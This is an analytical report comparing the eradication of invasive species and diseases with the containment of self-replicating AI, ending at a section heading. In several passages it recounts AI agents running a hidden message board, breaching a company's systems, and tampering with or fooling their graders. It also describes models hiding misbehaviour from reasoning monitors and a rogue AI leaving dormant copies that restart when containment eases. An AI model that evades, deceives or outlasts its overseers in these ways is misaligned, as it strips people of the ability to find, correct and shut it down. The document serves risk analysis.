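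OpenAI first told Reuters that it could not respond to a report it had not seen. It also denied unnamed sources' claim that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. The next day it acknowledged the "wiki incident" and said it had treated the behaviour as a research matter, unlike its agents' July breach of Hugging Face's systems. It promised a framework for reporting such cases, and *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first reports under it on 17 September. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report on the wiki but would not say when, according to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026). An early warning from OpenAI would have been more useful to the moderator than any of these responses.

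### Setting one species against another

If people are too slow to remove a replicator, another replicator might do it for them. Farmers and conservationists have tried this for more than a century through classical biological control, which means importing a natural enemy from the pest's home range and releasing it to breed and spread.

Most releases of insects to control insect pests fail. Matthew Cock and colleagues counted 6,158 such introductions up to 2010. About a third established a population, and only 10% brought the pest under satisfactory control. People often tried several species against the same pest, so the share of pests controlled was higher, at 29% of 588. Releases against weeds have succeeded more often. Mark Schwarzländer and colleagues found that 63% of them established a population and that two-thirds of the 175 target weeds came under at least some control.

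Serious side effects seem to be uncommon, at least for control agents used against weeds. Max Suckling and René Sforza found no known significant harm to other plants from more than 99% of 512 such agents. Insects that attack other insects have a less reassuring record. In North America, 16% of 313 introduced parasitic species have turned up in native hosts, and researchers have rarely checked how much they harm those hosts.

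The cane toad is the best-known failure. In 1935, Australian officials imported about 100 toads from Hawaii, bred them and released the young in Queensland to eat beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads had little effect on the beetles, because the adults fed high on the cane and the larvae lived underground. The toads ate many other animals instead, and their poison killed native predators that tried to eat them. There are now probably more than 200 million. Toads at the edge of their range have evolved longer legs, and their advance has sped up from about 10 kilometres a year to more than 50.

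Nobody had tested the toad properly, and a modern agency would almost certainly reject such an unselective predator. But a carefully chosen specialist has a different weakness, which a standard model of predators and prey makes clear. Let $N$ be the number of pests and $P$ the number of predators:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN - aNP, \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = baNP - mP.$$

Here $r$ is the pests' growth rate, $a$ the rate at which each predator finds and eats them, $b$ the number of new predators per pest eaten, and $m$ the predators' death rate. The predators can hold their numbers only if there are at least

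$$N^* = \frac{m}{ab}$$

pests. With $m = 0.5$, $a = 0.001$ and $b = 0.1$, that is 5,000. When there are fewer pests, the predators starve faster than they breed and the pests recover. A specialist can therefore suppress a pest for decades but will seldom finish it off. The predators that have wiped out species on islands, such as cats and rats, could live on other food while the last victims disappeared, and for the same reason they harmed many species at once.

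A specialist that is useful in one place can do harm in another. In the 1920s and 1930s, the moth *Cactoblastis cactorum* destroyed most of the prickly pear cactus that had overrun about 24 million hectares of Australia, which has no native cacti. In 1989 the moth turned up in Florida, where it now attacks native cacti.

### Worms that hunt worms

Creeper, a 1971 experiment, was one of the first programs that could move itself between computers. It travelled on the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner. Ray Tomlinson wrote a version that copied itself, then wrote Reaper to move through the network and delete Creeper. Reaper worked, but on a small network shared by colleagues.

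Welchia was a much larger test. In August 2003, a worm called Blaster spread through a flaw in Windows. A week later, an unknown programmer released Welchia, which entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, tried to download Microsoft's repair and restarted the machine. In terms of the three jobs, it cleaned the machine and, when the download worked, closed the hole, including on computers whose owners would never have done either.

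Welchia also did considerable damage. Each copy sent out a stream of test signals to find new machines, and the combined traffic clogged networks. The worm disrupted Air Canada's check-in systems and the US Navy's internal network, and in September the State Department had to suspend its system for checking visa applicants for several hours. The repair did not always install correctly. Welchia's author had, sensibly, programmed it to delete itself in 2004.

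Much of this harm follows from the task. A hunter must search everywhere its target might be, so if it searches as blindly as the worm, it will produce a similar amount of traffic. It must also enter machines without their owners' permission, or it will miss the ones whose owners are not paying attention.

Hajime, which appeared in 2016, competed with Mirai for the same household devices. It blocked the connections Mirai used to enter and displayed a message saying that its author was a "white hat", a well-meaning hacker. At one point it held roughly 300,000 devices. But Hajime didn't fix the underlying vulnerability, so its protection vanished whenever a device restarted, and Mirai's descendants outlasted it as a threat.

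The German police's update to Emotet was a better method than any of these worms. It went only to infected machines, it did not copy itself, and a known authority was responsible for it. Its reach still depended on the law and on access to the control servers. When the FBI used a similar method against the Coreflood network in 2011, the network shrank by 90% in the United States but only 75% worldwide.

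### Hunter-killers, digital vermin and an internet shutdown

In 2025, Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, considered what governments could do about a rogue AI that had already spread around the world. The analysis, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, includes two kinds of program that would work against such an AI.

A "hunter-killer" AI would find the rogue system's copies and destroy them. To succeed, it would need to be about as capable as its target. Vermeer warns that it might then escape control itself, or that the rogue AI might co-opt it. The cane toad is a loose parallel for only the first of these risks.

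"Digital vermin" would be much simpler than a hunter. These programs would multiply across networks and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed. They wouldn't have to recognise or defeat it, so they wouldn't need a hunter's dangerous capabilities, but they would take computing power from hospitals and banks too. They would also have to change as they spread to keep the rogue AI from removing them, which would make them hard to predict and perhaps impossible to recall. Vermeer treats both ideas as speculative. Welchia supports that caution, since it overloaded networks even though it was simple, meant to help and set to expire.

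Gruetzemacher (2026) is more willing to use such programs. The framework in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* sorts responses to a hostile AI into three severity classes and places "countermeasure AI" in the mildest, alongside closer monitoring and isolating particular systems. That is reasonable for a program that stays on its operators' own machines, but one that copies itself across other people's networks belongs in a more severe class because its operators may not be able to stop it.

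Vermeer also doubts that governments could shut down the internet. It consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, designed to reroute traffic when one fails, and their operators in rival countries would all have to act together. Cutting cables and destroying exchange points would be slow and enormously harmful. A third option, setting off nuclear weapons high above the Earth to disable electronics, would be even worse.

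Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. It would stop copies from reaching new machines, but copies with their own weights and electricity could keep running. Gruetzemacher points out that lifting containment before removing the threat restores the earlier conditions, and that an AI might leave dormant copies on scattered devices to reactivate once containment ends.

A shutdown would also hamper the clean-up, because most computer owners get software fixes over the internet. They would be cut off from those fixes, as the institutions that unplugged themselves in 1988 were. Governments would do better to prepare partial cuts that block suspicious traffic and access to large computing centres but leave open the channels that deliver fixes.

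## How can anyone show that nothing is left?

Nobody can prove that the last survivor is gone. Searchers can show that survivors are unlikely, but only if they know their detection sensitivity, which is the chance that one round of searching finds survivors if there are any. Without that number, a search that finds no rats might mean that the island has none or that the traps don't work. Similarly, if nothing grows from a spacecraft swab, the metal might be clean or the cells on it might be dormant.

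### What a clean search is worth

Suppose a team believes its eradication had a probability $p$ of success, and each search has a sensitivity $s$. If there are survivors, the chance that $n$ independent searches all miss them is $(1-s)^n$. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives the chance that survivors remain after $n$ clean searches:

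$$P_{\text{survivors}} = \frac{(1-p)(1-s)^n}{p + (1-p)(1-s)^n}.$$

With an 80% prior chance of success, the results are as follows.

| Clean searches | Chance of survivors, 70% sensitivity | Chance of survivors, 20% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 7% | 17% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 11% |
| 10 | Less than 0.001% | 2.6% |

The team with the weaker method would need about 16 clean searches to be as confident as the other team is after three.

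The prior matters too, as it did for the two tubes of Martian rock with the same test results. *Invasive species eradication* (Ramsey, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two islands where equally thorough searches find no rats. The island that a team covered completely with bait is more likely to be free of rats than the one where the bait had large gaps. A team that estimates its chance of success at 50% needs a search with 90% sensitivity to become more than 90% confident, while a team that starts at 80% needs only 60% sensitivity. Teams can base the prior on the results of similar campaigns, computer simulations or expert opinion, though experts who have just spent years on a campaign may be too optimistic about it.

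When managers clear a large area zone by zone, they can be less confident that the whole area is clear than that any one zone is. If they declare ten zones clear, each with 95% confidence, the chance that at least one still has survivors is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or 40%. Ramsey and colleagues therefore recommend that managers keep monitoring zones already declared clear. This monitoring can be cheap, for instance relying on reports from the public, because any survivors will breed and become easier to find.

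### Measuring sensitivity

The most direct way to measure sensitivity is to search for animals whose whereabouts are known. Researchers in Wellington, New Zealand, put radio collars on rats and found that a rat came across a detection device on 38% of nights and, when it did, interacted with it 34% of the time. That gives a 13% chance of detection per night, or 86% over two weeks if every night is independent. But a rat that avoids a device one night will probably avoid it the next, so the true two-week figure may be lower.

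Teams can use such data to calculate the sensitivity of a whole network of devices. In the model that Ramsey and colleagues describe, the chance that a device detects an animal falls with the distance $d$ from the centre of the animal's range:

$$g(d) = g_0\, e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

Here $g_0$ is the chance of detection at the centre, and $\sigma$ reflects how widely the animal roams. If $g_0$ is 10% per night and $\sigma$ is 50 metres, a device 100 metres away has a 1.4% chance of detecting the animal each night. The team adds up these chances across a map, giving more weight to places where survivors are likely to live. It usually calculates the chance of finding survivors if they occupy only one square of the map, because the aim is to find the last survivor.

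A lone animal can be hard to find. In 2004, New Zealand researchers released a radio-collared rat on a rat-free island of less than 10 hectares. It evaded their traps for ten weeks, then swam 400 metres to another island. They caught it 18 weeks after its release.

Trained dogs detect rats better than most devices do. In one test they found 87% of the rats on a 63-hectare island, but in another study they reliably detected rats only within about 8 metres of their path. When a rat reached New Zealand's Great Mercury Island, which already had a network of devices, Kim, Corson and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid eradication assessment (REA)*, calculated that adding a dog did more than anything else to raise the estimated probability that no rats remained. Searchers can also test soil or water for environmental DNA, the genetic traces animals leave behind. Such tests have outperformed cameras at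 detecting some small mammals, but as of 2023 nobody had measured how well they detect rats when very few are present.

A sensitivity measured for one target or location may not apply to another. *Reliable detection of low-density Pacific rats by using camera trapping* reports that tracking tunnels and chew cards that work for other rats may miss Pacific rats, and that predators that disturbed the devices probably frightened the rats away. Researchers who looked for gnaw marks on seeds calculated that collecting 2 to 56 seeds per island would give 95% confidence of detecting rodents. But Predator Free NZ's *Detecting rodents during a food glut* reports that they collected 865 seeds on Resolution Island without detecting the mice that live there.

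### When to stop looking

Many managers skip the calculation and wait a fixed time. For rodents and other animal pests, they commonly wait two years without a detection, the rule Weiss and colleagues used to judge eradications on French Pacific islands. For weeds, they often wait three to five years.

Waiting makes survivors easier to detect because they multiply. If a search has a 20% chance of detecting any one rat, and a single survivor has become a group of eleven, the chance of detecting at least one is $1 - 0.8^{11}$, or 91%. On Gough Island, surviving mice turned up within months of the baiting.

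Australian officials waited two years before declaring Kangaroo Island, which covers 4,405 square kilometres, free of feral pigs in June 2026. Searchers had targeted high-risk areas from July 2024 and found no sign of pigs. ConservationBytes' *World’s largest successful island-wide eradication of invasive pigs* (2026), a post by a member of the eradication programme's advisory committee, expresses "high confidence" in the result but gives no probability.

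British officials declared success too early in 2007, during the foot-and-mouth outbreak that began with the leak at Pirbright. In early September, about a month after the previous case, the government announced that the country was free of the disease and lifted the remaining restrictions. Within a week, vets confirmed a new case on another Surrey farm. Investigators later found a farm where animals had been infected for weeks without anyone noticing, and the virus's genes indicated that this farm linked the August and September cases. A month without reports was weak evidence that the disease was gone, because farmers and vets could miss mild cases.

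A fixed waiting period also ignores the cost of a mistake. Regan, McCarthy and colleagues (2006), in *Optimal eradication*, proposed that managers stop when the expected cost of searching outweighs the expected benefit. In simplified form, let $q$ be the current chance that survivors remain, $D$ the damage if the team stops too soon, and $C$ the cost of one more search. The search is worth doing if

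$$q \times s \times D > C.$$

Suppose a search costs \$50,000, an undetected survivor would cause \$10 million of damage, and the prior chance of success is again 80%. With 70% sensitivity, a third search has an expected benefit of about \$154,000 and a fourth only \$47,000, so the team should stop after three. If the potential damage were \$100 million, it should stop after five. With 20% sensitivity and the original \$10 million, it should search 11 times, and the chance of survivors would still be about 2%, higher than after three searches with 70% sensitivity.

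$q$ and $D$ are hard to estimate. Regan and colleagues applied their rule to bitterweed, a plant poisonous to livestock that Queensland had spent almost four decades eradicating. They found that three years of surveys that found no plants were enough, and that the programme had been more cautious than necessary. Rout and McCarthy (2008), in *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species*, used the same data but estimated the chance of survivors from the dates of past sightings, and concluded that 11 years were needed.

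Bitterweed may since have returned. According to Brisbane City Council's *Bitter weed*, officials did not think the plant was in Australia when they drafted Queensland's 2014 biosecurity law. But the Queensland Government's *Bitterweed* now lists it at one location, near Mount Tarampa. If that entry is current, either some seeds outlasted the programme, which would mean it stopped too soon, or new ones arrived, perhaps in hay or on a vehicle.

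### Smallpox and rinderpest

Smallpox was unusually easy to search for. Nearly everyone who caught it developed a visible rash, many survivors had scarred faces, and no animals carried the virus. The last person to catch it naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia who fell ill in October 1977.

The World Health Organization (WHO) required at least two years of active searching after a country's last known smallpox case. Health workers went from house to house with photographs of patients and checked young children for scars that would reveal recent outbreaks. WHO also offered a reward for reporting a case and raised it to \$1,000 in 1978. Most suspected cases were chickenpox or other rashes, and these false alarms were evidence that people would have reported smallpox if they had seen it. Commissions of outside experts then reviewed each country's records and visited the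 areas where cases were most likely to have been missed. A global commission certified eradication in December 1979, and WHO's member states endorsed its conclusion in May 1980.

Showing that rinderpest, a deadly viral disease of cattle, was gone also required blood tests, because some strains caused only mild illness. Vaccinated and infected animals had the same antibodies, so countries had to stop vaccinating before they could look for hidden infections. Antibodies in an animal born after vaccination ended would mean that the virus was still spreading. The last confirmed outbreak was in Kenya in 2001, and international agencies declared the disease eradicated in 2011.

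Both declarations meant that the virus no longer spread in people or animals, but both viruses survived in laboratories. In 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of smallpox after the virus escaped from a laboratory in her building. WHO persuaded other laboratories to destroy or hand over their stocks, and since the 1980s only two official collections have remained, now in Atlanta and in Koltsovo, Siberia. Governments have repeatedly postponed destroying them. In 2014 forgotten smallpox vials from the 1950s turned up in a cold store in Maryland, and at least two still contained live virus.

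After rinderpest was declared eradicated, a survey found 44 laboratories in 35 countries that held the virus or related samples. Pirbright, which had one of the largest collections, destroyed more than 3,000 vials in 2019 after recording the viruses' genetic sequences. That removed the risk of a leak from those vials, but someone might still use the sequences to rebuild the virus. Canadian scientists had already reconstructed horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA ordered by mail.

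### Seeds in the soil

Ecologists call the dormant seeds in soil a seed bank. A search for plants will not reveal them, so their lifespan determines how long a team must keep watching.

Red witchweed, a crop parasite, can produce half a million tiny seeds per plant. Smith, Birch and Vitelli (2025), in *Ding Dong the Witch Is (Nearly) Dead*, report that the seeds survive for up to 14 years when buried about 1.5 metres deep, but for less than nine at 30 centimetres. After farmers near Mackay, Queensland, found the weed in 2013, an eradication team tried to kill the seeds by planting soya beans, whose roots trigger germination but cannot feed the seedlings, and by injecting ethylene gas, which also triggers germination. To reveal seeds hidden in the soil, the team planted rows of maize, on which witchweed can grow, and inspected them for the weed every five to ten days.

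The team measured its progress with canisters of seed that it had buried in 2016 and dug up later. After almost ten years of treatment, it estimated that the seed bank had fallen by 99.98%. That reduction could still leave many seeds, because an earlier estimate had put the seed bank at a million per square metre. If that density held across a field, 200 seeds per square metre would remain, or two million per hectare.

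Each infested paddock earns points for treatments and for surveys that find no witchweed. At 100 points the team may release it from quarantine, but a single witchweed plant resets the score to zero. In the United States, less than 1% of the sites released under such a system later turned out to have witchweed. The system's weakness is that it only covers paddocks known to be infested. In January 2024, surveyors found a dense infestation in a neighbouring paddock where nobody had seen or treated the weed, and 14 more plants came up there in early 2025.

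Smith and colleagues planned to monitor each paddock for ten years after its release. In June 2026 a group of Australian governments and farming bodies approved a final surveillance plan that ends in June 2030, according to the Department of Agriculture's *National Management Group Communiqué* (2026). In the paddock where plants emerged in 2025, the search will end only about five years later, so deeply buried seeds could outlast it.

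### Searching for copies of an AI

The following points about AI are inferences. Waiting would help defenders find active copies, because those would keep multiplying, but not stored ones. Unlike seeds, which eventually die, a file of weights does not lose its ability to run, and anyone who has it can move it to a new drive before the old one fails. Defenders therefore could not conclude that stored copies were gone, however long they went without detecting an active one.

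Gruetzemacher warns that an AI could leave dormant copies of itself. In one example, an AI splits its weights across many household devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When news reports suggest that governments are relaxing containment, the program restarts the model across those devices with a prompt written in advance. Replacing the network and computing hardware would give nearly complete confidence that the threat was gone, but Gruetzemacher thinks governments would be unlikely to do this except after an enormous disaster. The framework does not specify how anyone would verify that the threat was over.

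A search for copies would have to cover many places, and no single organisation has access to them all.

| Where copies might be | Who could search | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rented servers | Hosting companies | Encrypted disks |
| Company and university networks | Their own security staff | Old backups and unlisted machines |
| Household devices | Owners, or manufacturers through software updates | Devices that no longer receive updates |
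| Mailboxes, wikis and agents' saved notes | The companies and people who run them | Reworded instructions |
| Disconnected drives | Whoever holds them, or police with a warrant | Any drive nobody knows about |

Even finding a file might not show that a replicator has survived. The formula above assumes that searchers never mistake something harmless for a survivor. If a replicator ran on a popular open-weight model, thousands of people would have the same weights for ordinary reasons. Searchers would have to look for the replicator's instructions and software instead, which may amount to a few kilobytes of text.

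Hidden copies cause a worse problem, because the formula also assumes that searches are independent. Suppose again that there is a 20% chance of survivors and that searches have 70% sensitivity, but that if there are survivors, there is a 10% chance that this kind of search can never detect them. Three clean searches then leave a 3% chance of survivors instead of 0.7%, and more searches of the same kind cannot bring it below 2.4%. Defenders would need to combine disk scans with a different method, such as monitoring electricity use or network traffic. Conservationists likewise combine cameras, dogs and traps to detect rats that avoid one of them.

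Defenders could measure their sensitivity by having an independent team hide harmless files that resemble the replicator but cannot run, without telling the searchers where they are. Security companies already use harmless test files to check that antivirus software is working. If the searchers found all 50 of 50 planted files, they could be 95% confident that their sensitivity for such files was at least 94%. This result would apply only to copies no better hidden than the planted files, so the team hiding them should be as resourceful as the AI.

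## Where does the comparison between organisms and AI break down?

AI replicators can be harder to contain than organisms because they can cross the world in hours, start again from public files and learn how defenders are searching for them. But they also need machines that people own and power, and researchers can test them as often as they like, which makes containment easier. These differences affect how far the earlier figures apply to AI.

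### Open borders and public seeds

The screwworm took about three years to spread from Panama to American ranches. Palisade's chain of copies passed through machines in four countries in under three hours, and a prompt could travel as far in seconds. Few networks have barriers like the glaciers that kept rats out of cleared zones on South Georgia. A network with no outside connections is isolated like an island, but most organisations could not work that way. The faster spread makes containment harder and is another reason not to apply the 88% success rate on islands to AI.

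Public weights also make containment harder. Only two laboratories officially hold smallpox, whereas people all over the world have saved popular open-weight models, and nobody has a list of who holds copies. These copies make reinvasion rates from conservation a less reliable guide for AI. Rats returned to a fifth of the islands that teams had cleared. Conservationists can lower that risk by inspecting boats, but nobody can inspect every hard drive. If there were a 10% chance each year that somebody released an AI replicator again, the chance of going ten years without a release would be only $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, however thorough the clean-up had been.

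However, a model's weights can't spread until somebody adds the necessary software and instructions. A second release would also achieve less if owners had repaired their machines after the first.

### Replicators that learn how people hunt them

Slow-acting poisons work partly because rats can learn only from what happens to them and to other rats. An AI agent could read the defenders' published methods before encountering any of those methods.

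Agents have already studied the people and programs checking on them. Those on the German wiki noticed the order in which a moderator was deleting pages. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a test at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents put much of their effort into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

Boudry objects in *What Does AI Want?* that such behaviour only looks like deception, because nothing about a model's future depends on whether it fools anyone. That may be true, but a searcher will miss a hidden copy whether or not the copy has any interest in hiding.

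A replicator that worked out the search method could lower detection sensitivity. In the earlier example, three clean searches with 70% sensitivity cut the chance of survivors from 20% to 0.7%. If sensitivity fell to 20%, the chance after three clean searches would be 11%. The searchers would still believe it was 0.7%, because they had measured sensitivity on targets that were not trying to avoid them.

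### Does imperfect control select for escape?

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, argue that partial control could make AI replicators harder to control. Their argument has four main premises:

1. Natural selection needs only things that make copies of themselves, with inherited differences that affect how many copies they leave. It does not need genes or cells.
2. AI systems are coming close to meeting these conditions.
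3. Selection is fairly safe in "breeder" scenarios, where people decide which versions reproduce. In "ecosystem" scenarios, whatever spreads best wins, and this reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception even in very simple systems.
4. Any control short of perfect gives the biggest advantage to versions that can get around it.

They conclude that people must keep complete, centralised control over AI reproduction, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

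Evidence for the third premise includes Tierra, a digital world that the ecologist Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago, in which small programs competed for memory and processing time. The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes how some programs evolved into parasites that used their neighbours' copying instructions, how hosts became resistant and how other programs then exploited the parasites.

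The fourth premise is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a control measure removes 99% of ordinary copies in each round but only half of an evasive variant, and that both kinds regrow equally fast between rounds. If $r_0$ is the initial ratio of evasive to ordinary copies, the ratio after $n$ rounds is

$$r_n = r_0 \left(\frac{0.5}{0.01}\right)^n = r_0 \times 50^n.$$

If evasive copies start at one in a million, they outnumber ordinary ones by about six to one after four rounds. This argument depends on an evasive variant existing, since otherwise $r_0$ is zero and stays zero, and on the population surviving the first round.

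Manufacturers introduced the first blood-thinning rat and mouse poisons around 1950, and resistant rodents appeared in Britain before the end of the decade. Stronger poisons followed in the 1970s but only partly overcame the resistance. In *Distribution and frequency of Vkorc1 polymorphisms in house mice and Norway rats*, Yu, Toledo and colleagues (2026) tested 147 mice and 143 rats from cities in the north-eastern United States for resistance mutations. The table compares their results with British results from BPCA, a pest control trade body, and Australian results from *Detection of Vkorc1 single nucleotide polymorphisms indicates the presence of anticoagulant rodenticide* and *Mus musculus populations in Western Australia lack VKORC1 mutations conferring resistance*.

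| Place | House mice with a known resistance mutation | Rats with one |
|---|---|---|
| North-eastern United States | At least 69% | None |
| United Kingdom | 94.6% | 77.9% |
| Perth, Australia | None | 80% of black rats |

The British figures may be too high, since BPCA warns that the samples may not be representative. All the studies covered a single gene, and rodents can also resist poison in other ways. Still, the overall pattern supports the fourth premise, because decades of partial control have left many rodent populations with a high proportion of resistant animals.

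In the American cities, the mice carried known resistance mutations and the rats did not, while in Perth the reverse was true. Long use of poison therefore did not produce the same result everywhere. One likely reason is that selection can only favour a mutation that has already appeared or arrived from elsewhere.

A single failed eradication campaign may not select for resistance. In 2011, a team dropped brodifacoum bait on Henderson Island in the South Pacific. It killed nearly every rat, but an estimated 60 to 80 survived and the population recovered. Two years later, researchers caught 58 rats there and gave most of them measured doses of the poison. *Rat eradication comes within a whisker!* reports no sign of resistance, so the survivors probably hadn't eaten enough bait. Most successful rodent eradications on islands have used anticoagulants like brodifacoum, according to *Anticoagulant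 residues associated with an attempted rodent eradication*. Imperfect control seems most dangerous when it continues for years and leaves many survivors to breed.

### Exact copies do not evolve

A computer normally copies a file of weights without changing a single bit, so a million copies contain no variation for selection to act on. Müller and colleagues' argument can obscure this advantage of software. Ray had to build copying errors into Tierra. Hossaini (2025) notes in *Modelling the Threat from AI* that computer viruses, as far as anyone knows, do not mutate spontaneously, though some hackers write viruses that alter their own code.

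Something else therefore has to change the copies. People already change open-weight models by training them further, merging two models or attaching adapters, which are small files that adjust a model's behaviour. The text and software around a model can also change without anyone's help. In the experiments described earlier, small models got better at spreading when previous copies left them notes, and the Toronto worm sometimes rewrote its own code. Unlike mutations, these changes were not random. An agent that fails to enter a machine can work out why and pass the solution on, whereas surviving poison does not improve the genes a rat passes to its young. If AI replicators did evolve, they might do so much faster than rodents, and $R$, which the earlier growth calculations treat as fixed, could rise during an outbreak.

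Müller and colleagues also argue that breeding makes AI harder to control. Farmers select cows for milk, which does not help a cow escape, but companies select AI systems for intelligence, which might help them escape. Boudry answers that computers have become far better at chess than any person without becoming harder to control. However, chess skill is useless for breaking into a server, and companies also want the system administration skills behind Claude's progress in Palisade's tests. This supports Müller and colleagues' view that selection could make AI systems better able to escape, but it does not show whether the systems will try.

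The disagreement predates their paper. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition would favour selfish AI. Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine* that this would be a grave danger only if AI systems reproduced without human supervision. Müller and colleagues take a middle position. They think AI is approaching uncontrolled evolution but has not reached it.

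Their demand for complete control is stronger than their argument requires. In the example above, the evasive variant loses half its copies in each round, so it dies out too unless the surviving copies more than double before the next round. Defenders need to hold $R$ below 1 for every variant that exists, which is difficult but doesn't require complete control.

Harsher penalties may not help. In Lo and Zhao's mathematical model, people restrict AI systems they judge to be self-serving, but sometimes misjudge them. Moderate penalties favour genuine compliance, while very strong ones can make faking compliance or evading the checks more rewarding than complying. The model rests on assumptions rather than data, but Lo and Zhao cite an experiment with a similar result. Researchers penalised AI models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, and under strong pressure the models hid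 the misbehaviour instead of stopping. Developers should therefore make their tests more accurate before increasing the penalties for failing them.

### Scarce hardware

A microbe that could live on Mars would need no human help, whereas AI replicators run on machines that people buy, power and repair, and they compete with the owners for computing time. This makes containment easier and lowers the estimate that a copy in Palisade's tests might produce 14 more.

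If a fraction $f$ of suitable machines is protected or already infected, the reproduction number falls to

$$R_{\text{eff}} = R(1-f).$$

If each copy of an AI would produce $R$ new copies on average when no machines are protected, the average drops below 1 once the protected fraction of machines, $f$, exceeds $1 - 1/R$. Epidemiologists use the same formula to calculate how many people to vaccinate. The threshold is 93% of machines when $R = 14$ and 50% when $R = 2$. Applying the formula to AI is an inference, and it assumes that copies choose their targets at random.

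Hossaini suggests using energy audits to look for self-sustaining digital agents. A data-centre GPU that draws 700 watts uses about 500 kilowatt-hours in a month, more than half of what an average American home uses, so an owner might notice if an idle one started working. The method would be much weaker in a busy data centre, and nearly useless for a TV box that draws a few watts.

Dependence on people may also limit the worst outcomes. In Lo and Zhao's model, AI systems that cannot recover from failures by themselves never drive humanity to extinction, because harming people also weakens the AI. That protection disappears if AI systems learn to recover by themselves.

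### Records, shared weaknesses and repeatable tests

Computers can log their activity, so investigators who discover how a replicator communicates can search last month's records for the same pattern. Nobody can find out where a rat was last month unless it was wearing a tracking collar. Logs should raise detection sensitivity, provided they go to a separate machine, because a replicator with administrator control could delete any that stay on the infected one.

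Identical copies also share weaknesses. Suppose a countermeasure has a 99% chance of working on each of 1,000 copies of a replicator. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that it works on all of them is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 1 in 23,000. If the copies are identical and run under the same conditions, it will probably work on all or none, so the chance stays near 99%. The island calculation, in which success became less likely as the area to clear grew, is therefore too pessimistic for identical copies that defenders can reach. It fits better if the copies use different settings or run on very different machines.

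Researchers can also experiment on an AI replicator repeatedly. No experiment could determine the chance that an Earth microbe would grow on Mars, but the Toronto team could release its worm many times and measure how far it spread. A developer could run 93,616 trials, as many as the insects required to demonstrate probit 9. But running one model that many times in the same test is like testing clones of one insect, so the trials would need varied instructions, tools and networks. The results would also go out of date quickly, as Claude's early results in Palisade's tests did.

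### How fast people repair software

Conservationists cannot make every island bird resistant to rats, but a software maker can, in principle, send a fix to every machine in the world on the same day. A company that runs its own model can come close to this, because a single change to its service affects every agent that uses it.

Repairs that depend on other people take much longer. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organisations took about 55 days to repair half of the critical flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and that about 8% were still open after a year. If a replicator doubled every three days, as in the forecast for household devices, one copy would become about 330,000 in 55 days.

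Even well-known software flaws can remain unrepaired. In April 2014, researchers announced Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read private data from web servers. Zakir Durumeric and colleagues scanned popular websites two days later and found that about 11% of those with encrypted connections were vulnerable. The share fell to about 3% within weeks and then hardly changed. Warning the owners helped. About 40% of the operators the team contacted then repaired their servers, compared with 27% of those it had not yet contacted.

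These delays make the 93% threshold look hard to meet. Verizon counted flaws rather than machines, but if machines followed the same pattern, repairs alone would take about a year to reach 93%. The repairs would also have to cover every flaw the replicator could use. Repairs are easier to distribute in software than in biology, but so far people have wasted much of that advantage.

### Known and unknown dangers

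Planetary scientists plan as if Martian samples contain life, because nobody knows whether they do. Tests have already shown AI replicating on weakly defended machines, though it is uncertain how far a replicator would spread on real networks and how much harm it would do. This evidence makes precautions easier to justify. It also makes the one-in-a-million limit a poor fit for AI, because developers can measure part of what planetary scientists have to assume. The limit would be needlessly strict for a model too weak to replicate, and might be too loose for one that reliably could.

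Müller and colleagues still rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. They want regulators to plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry replies that precautions can also kill. His example is the decision by several countries in 2021 to suspend AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine over rare blood clots. He says the disease caused far more clots than the vaccine did. Boudry is right that a general appeal to precaution ignores the costs of precautions, but he also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. On self-replicating AI, the two sides disagree more about how urgent the danger is than about what to prohibit.

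### When a comparison can support a number

A formula from biology also applies to AI if its assumptions hold. Any population that multiplies will shrink when $R$ is below 1, and Bayes' theorem works the same way for rats and files. But the values measured in organisms can't be reused for AI. For example, a 13% nightly chance of detecting a rat in Wellington depends on how rats move and react to traps.

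Measured rates apply to AI only where the same causes are at work, so the success rates for islands don't carry over. Measurements of human behavior are more useful. The staff who would have to repair machines during an AI outbreak are the same sort of people whose delays Verizon measured, so 55 days is a reasonable first estimate until somebody measures the response to a real outbreak. Laboratory accidents also came largely from human error, but the records don't show how much work was done in total, so they can't be used to calculate a rate.

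The 300,000-spore limit for Mars landers and the one-in-a-million limit for Mars samples are conventions. Citing them as evidence for an AI limit would make a political choice look like a measurement. The procedure of setting a limit before the test and naming who decides unclear cases does carry over to AI.

Rana and Singh want measurable thresholds, and they want regulators to assess the whole system around a model as well as the model itself. Biology can help design tests for setting those thresholds, but the tests will have to be run on AI systems and repeated as the systems change.

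## What standards, checks and failure rates follow for AI?

As of December 2026, the main AI laws in Europe and the United States set no limit on how likely an AI system may be to copy itself out of its developer's control. A limit borrowed from planetary protection would not fill this gap. If people ran AI agents a billion times a year, a one-in-a-million risk each time would add up to about a thousand releases a year, and nobody could test whether an agent met a limit strict enough to prevent them. Developers would have to rely on several separate barriers that an agent cannot alter, and prepare for those barriers to fail. Applying biological practices to AI in this way is an inference.

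### Existing rules on replication

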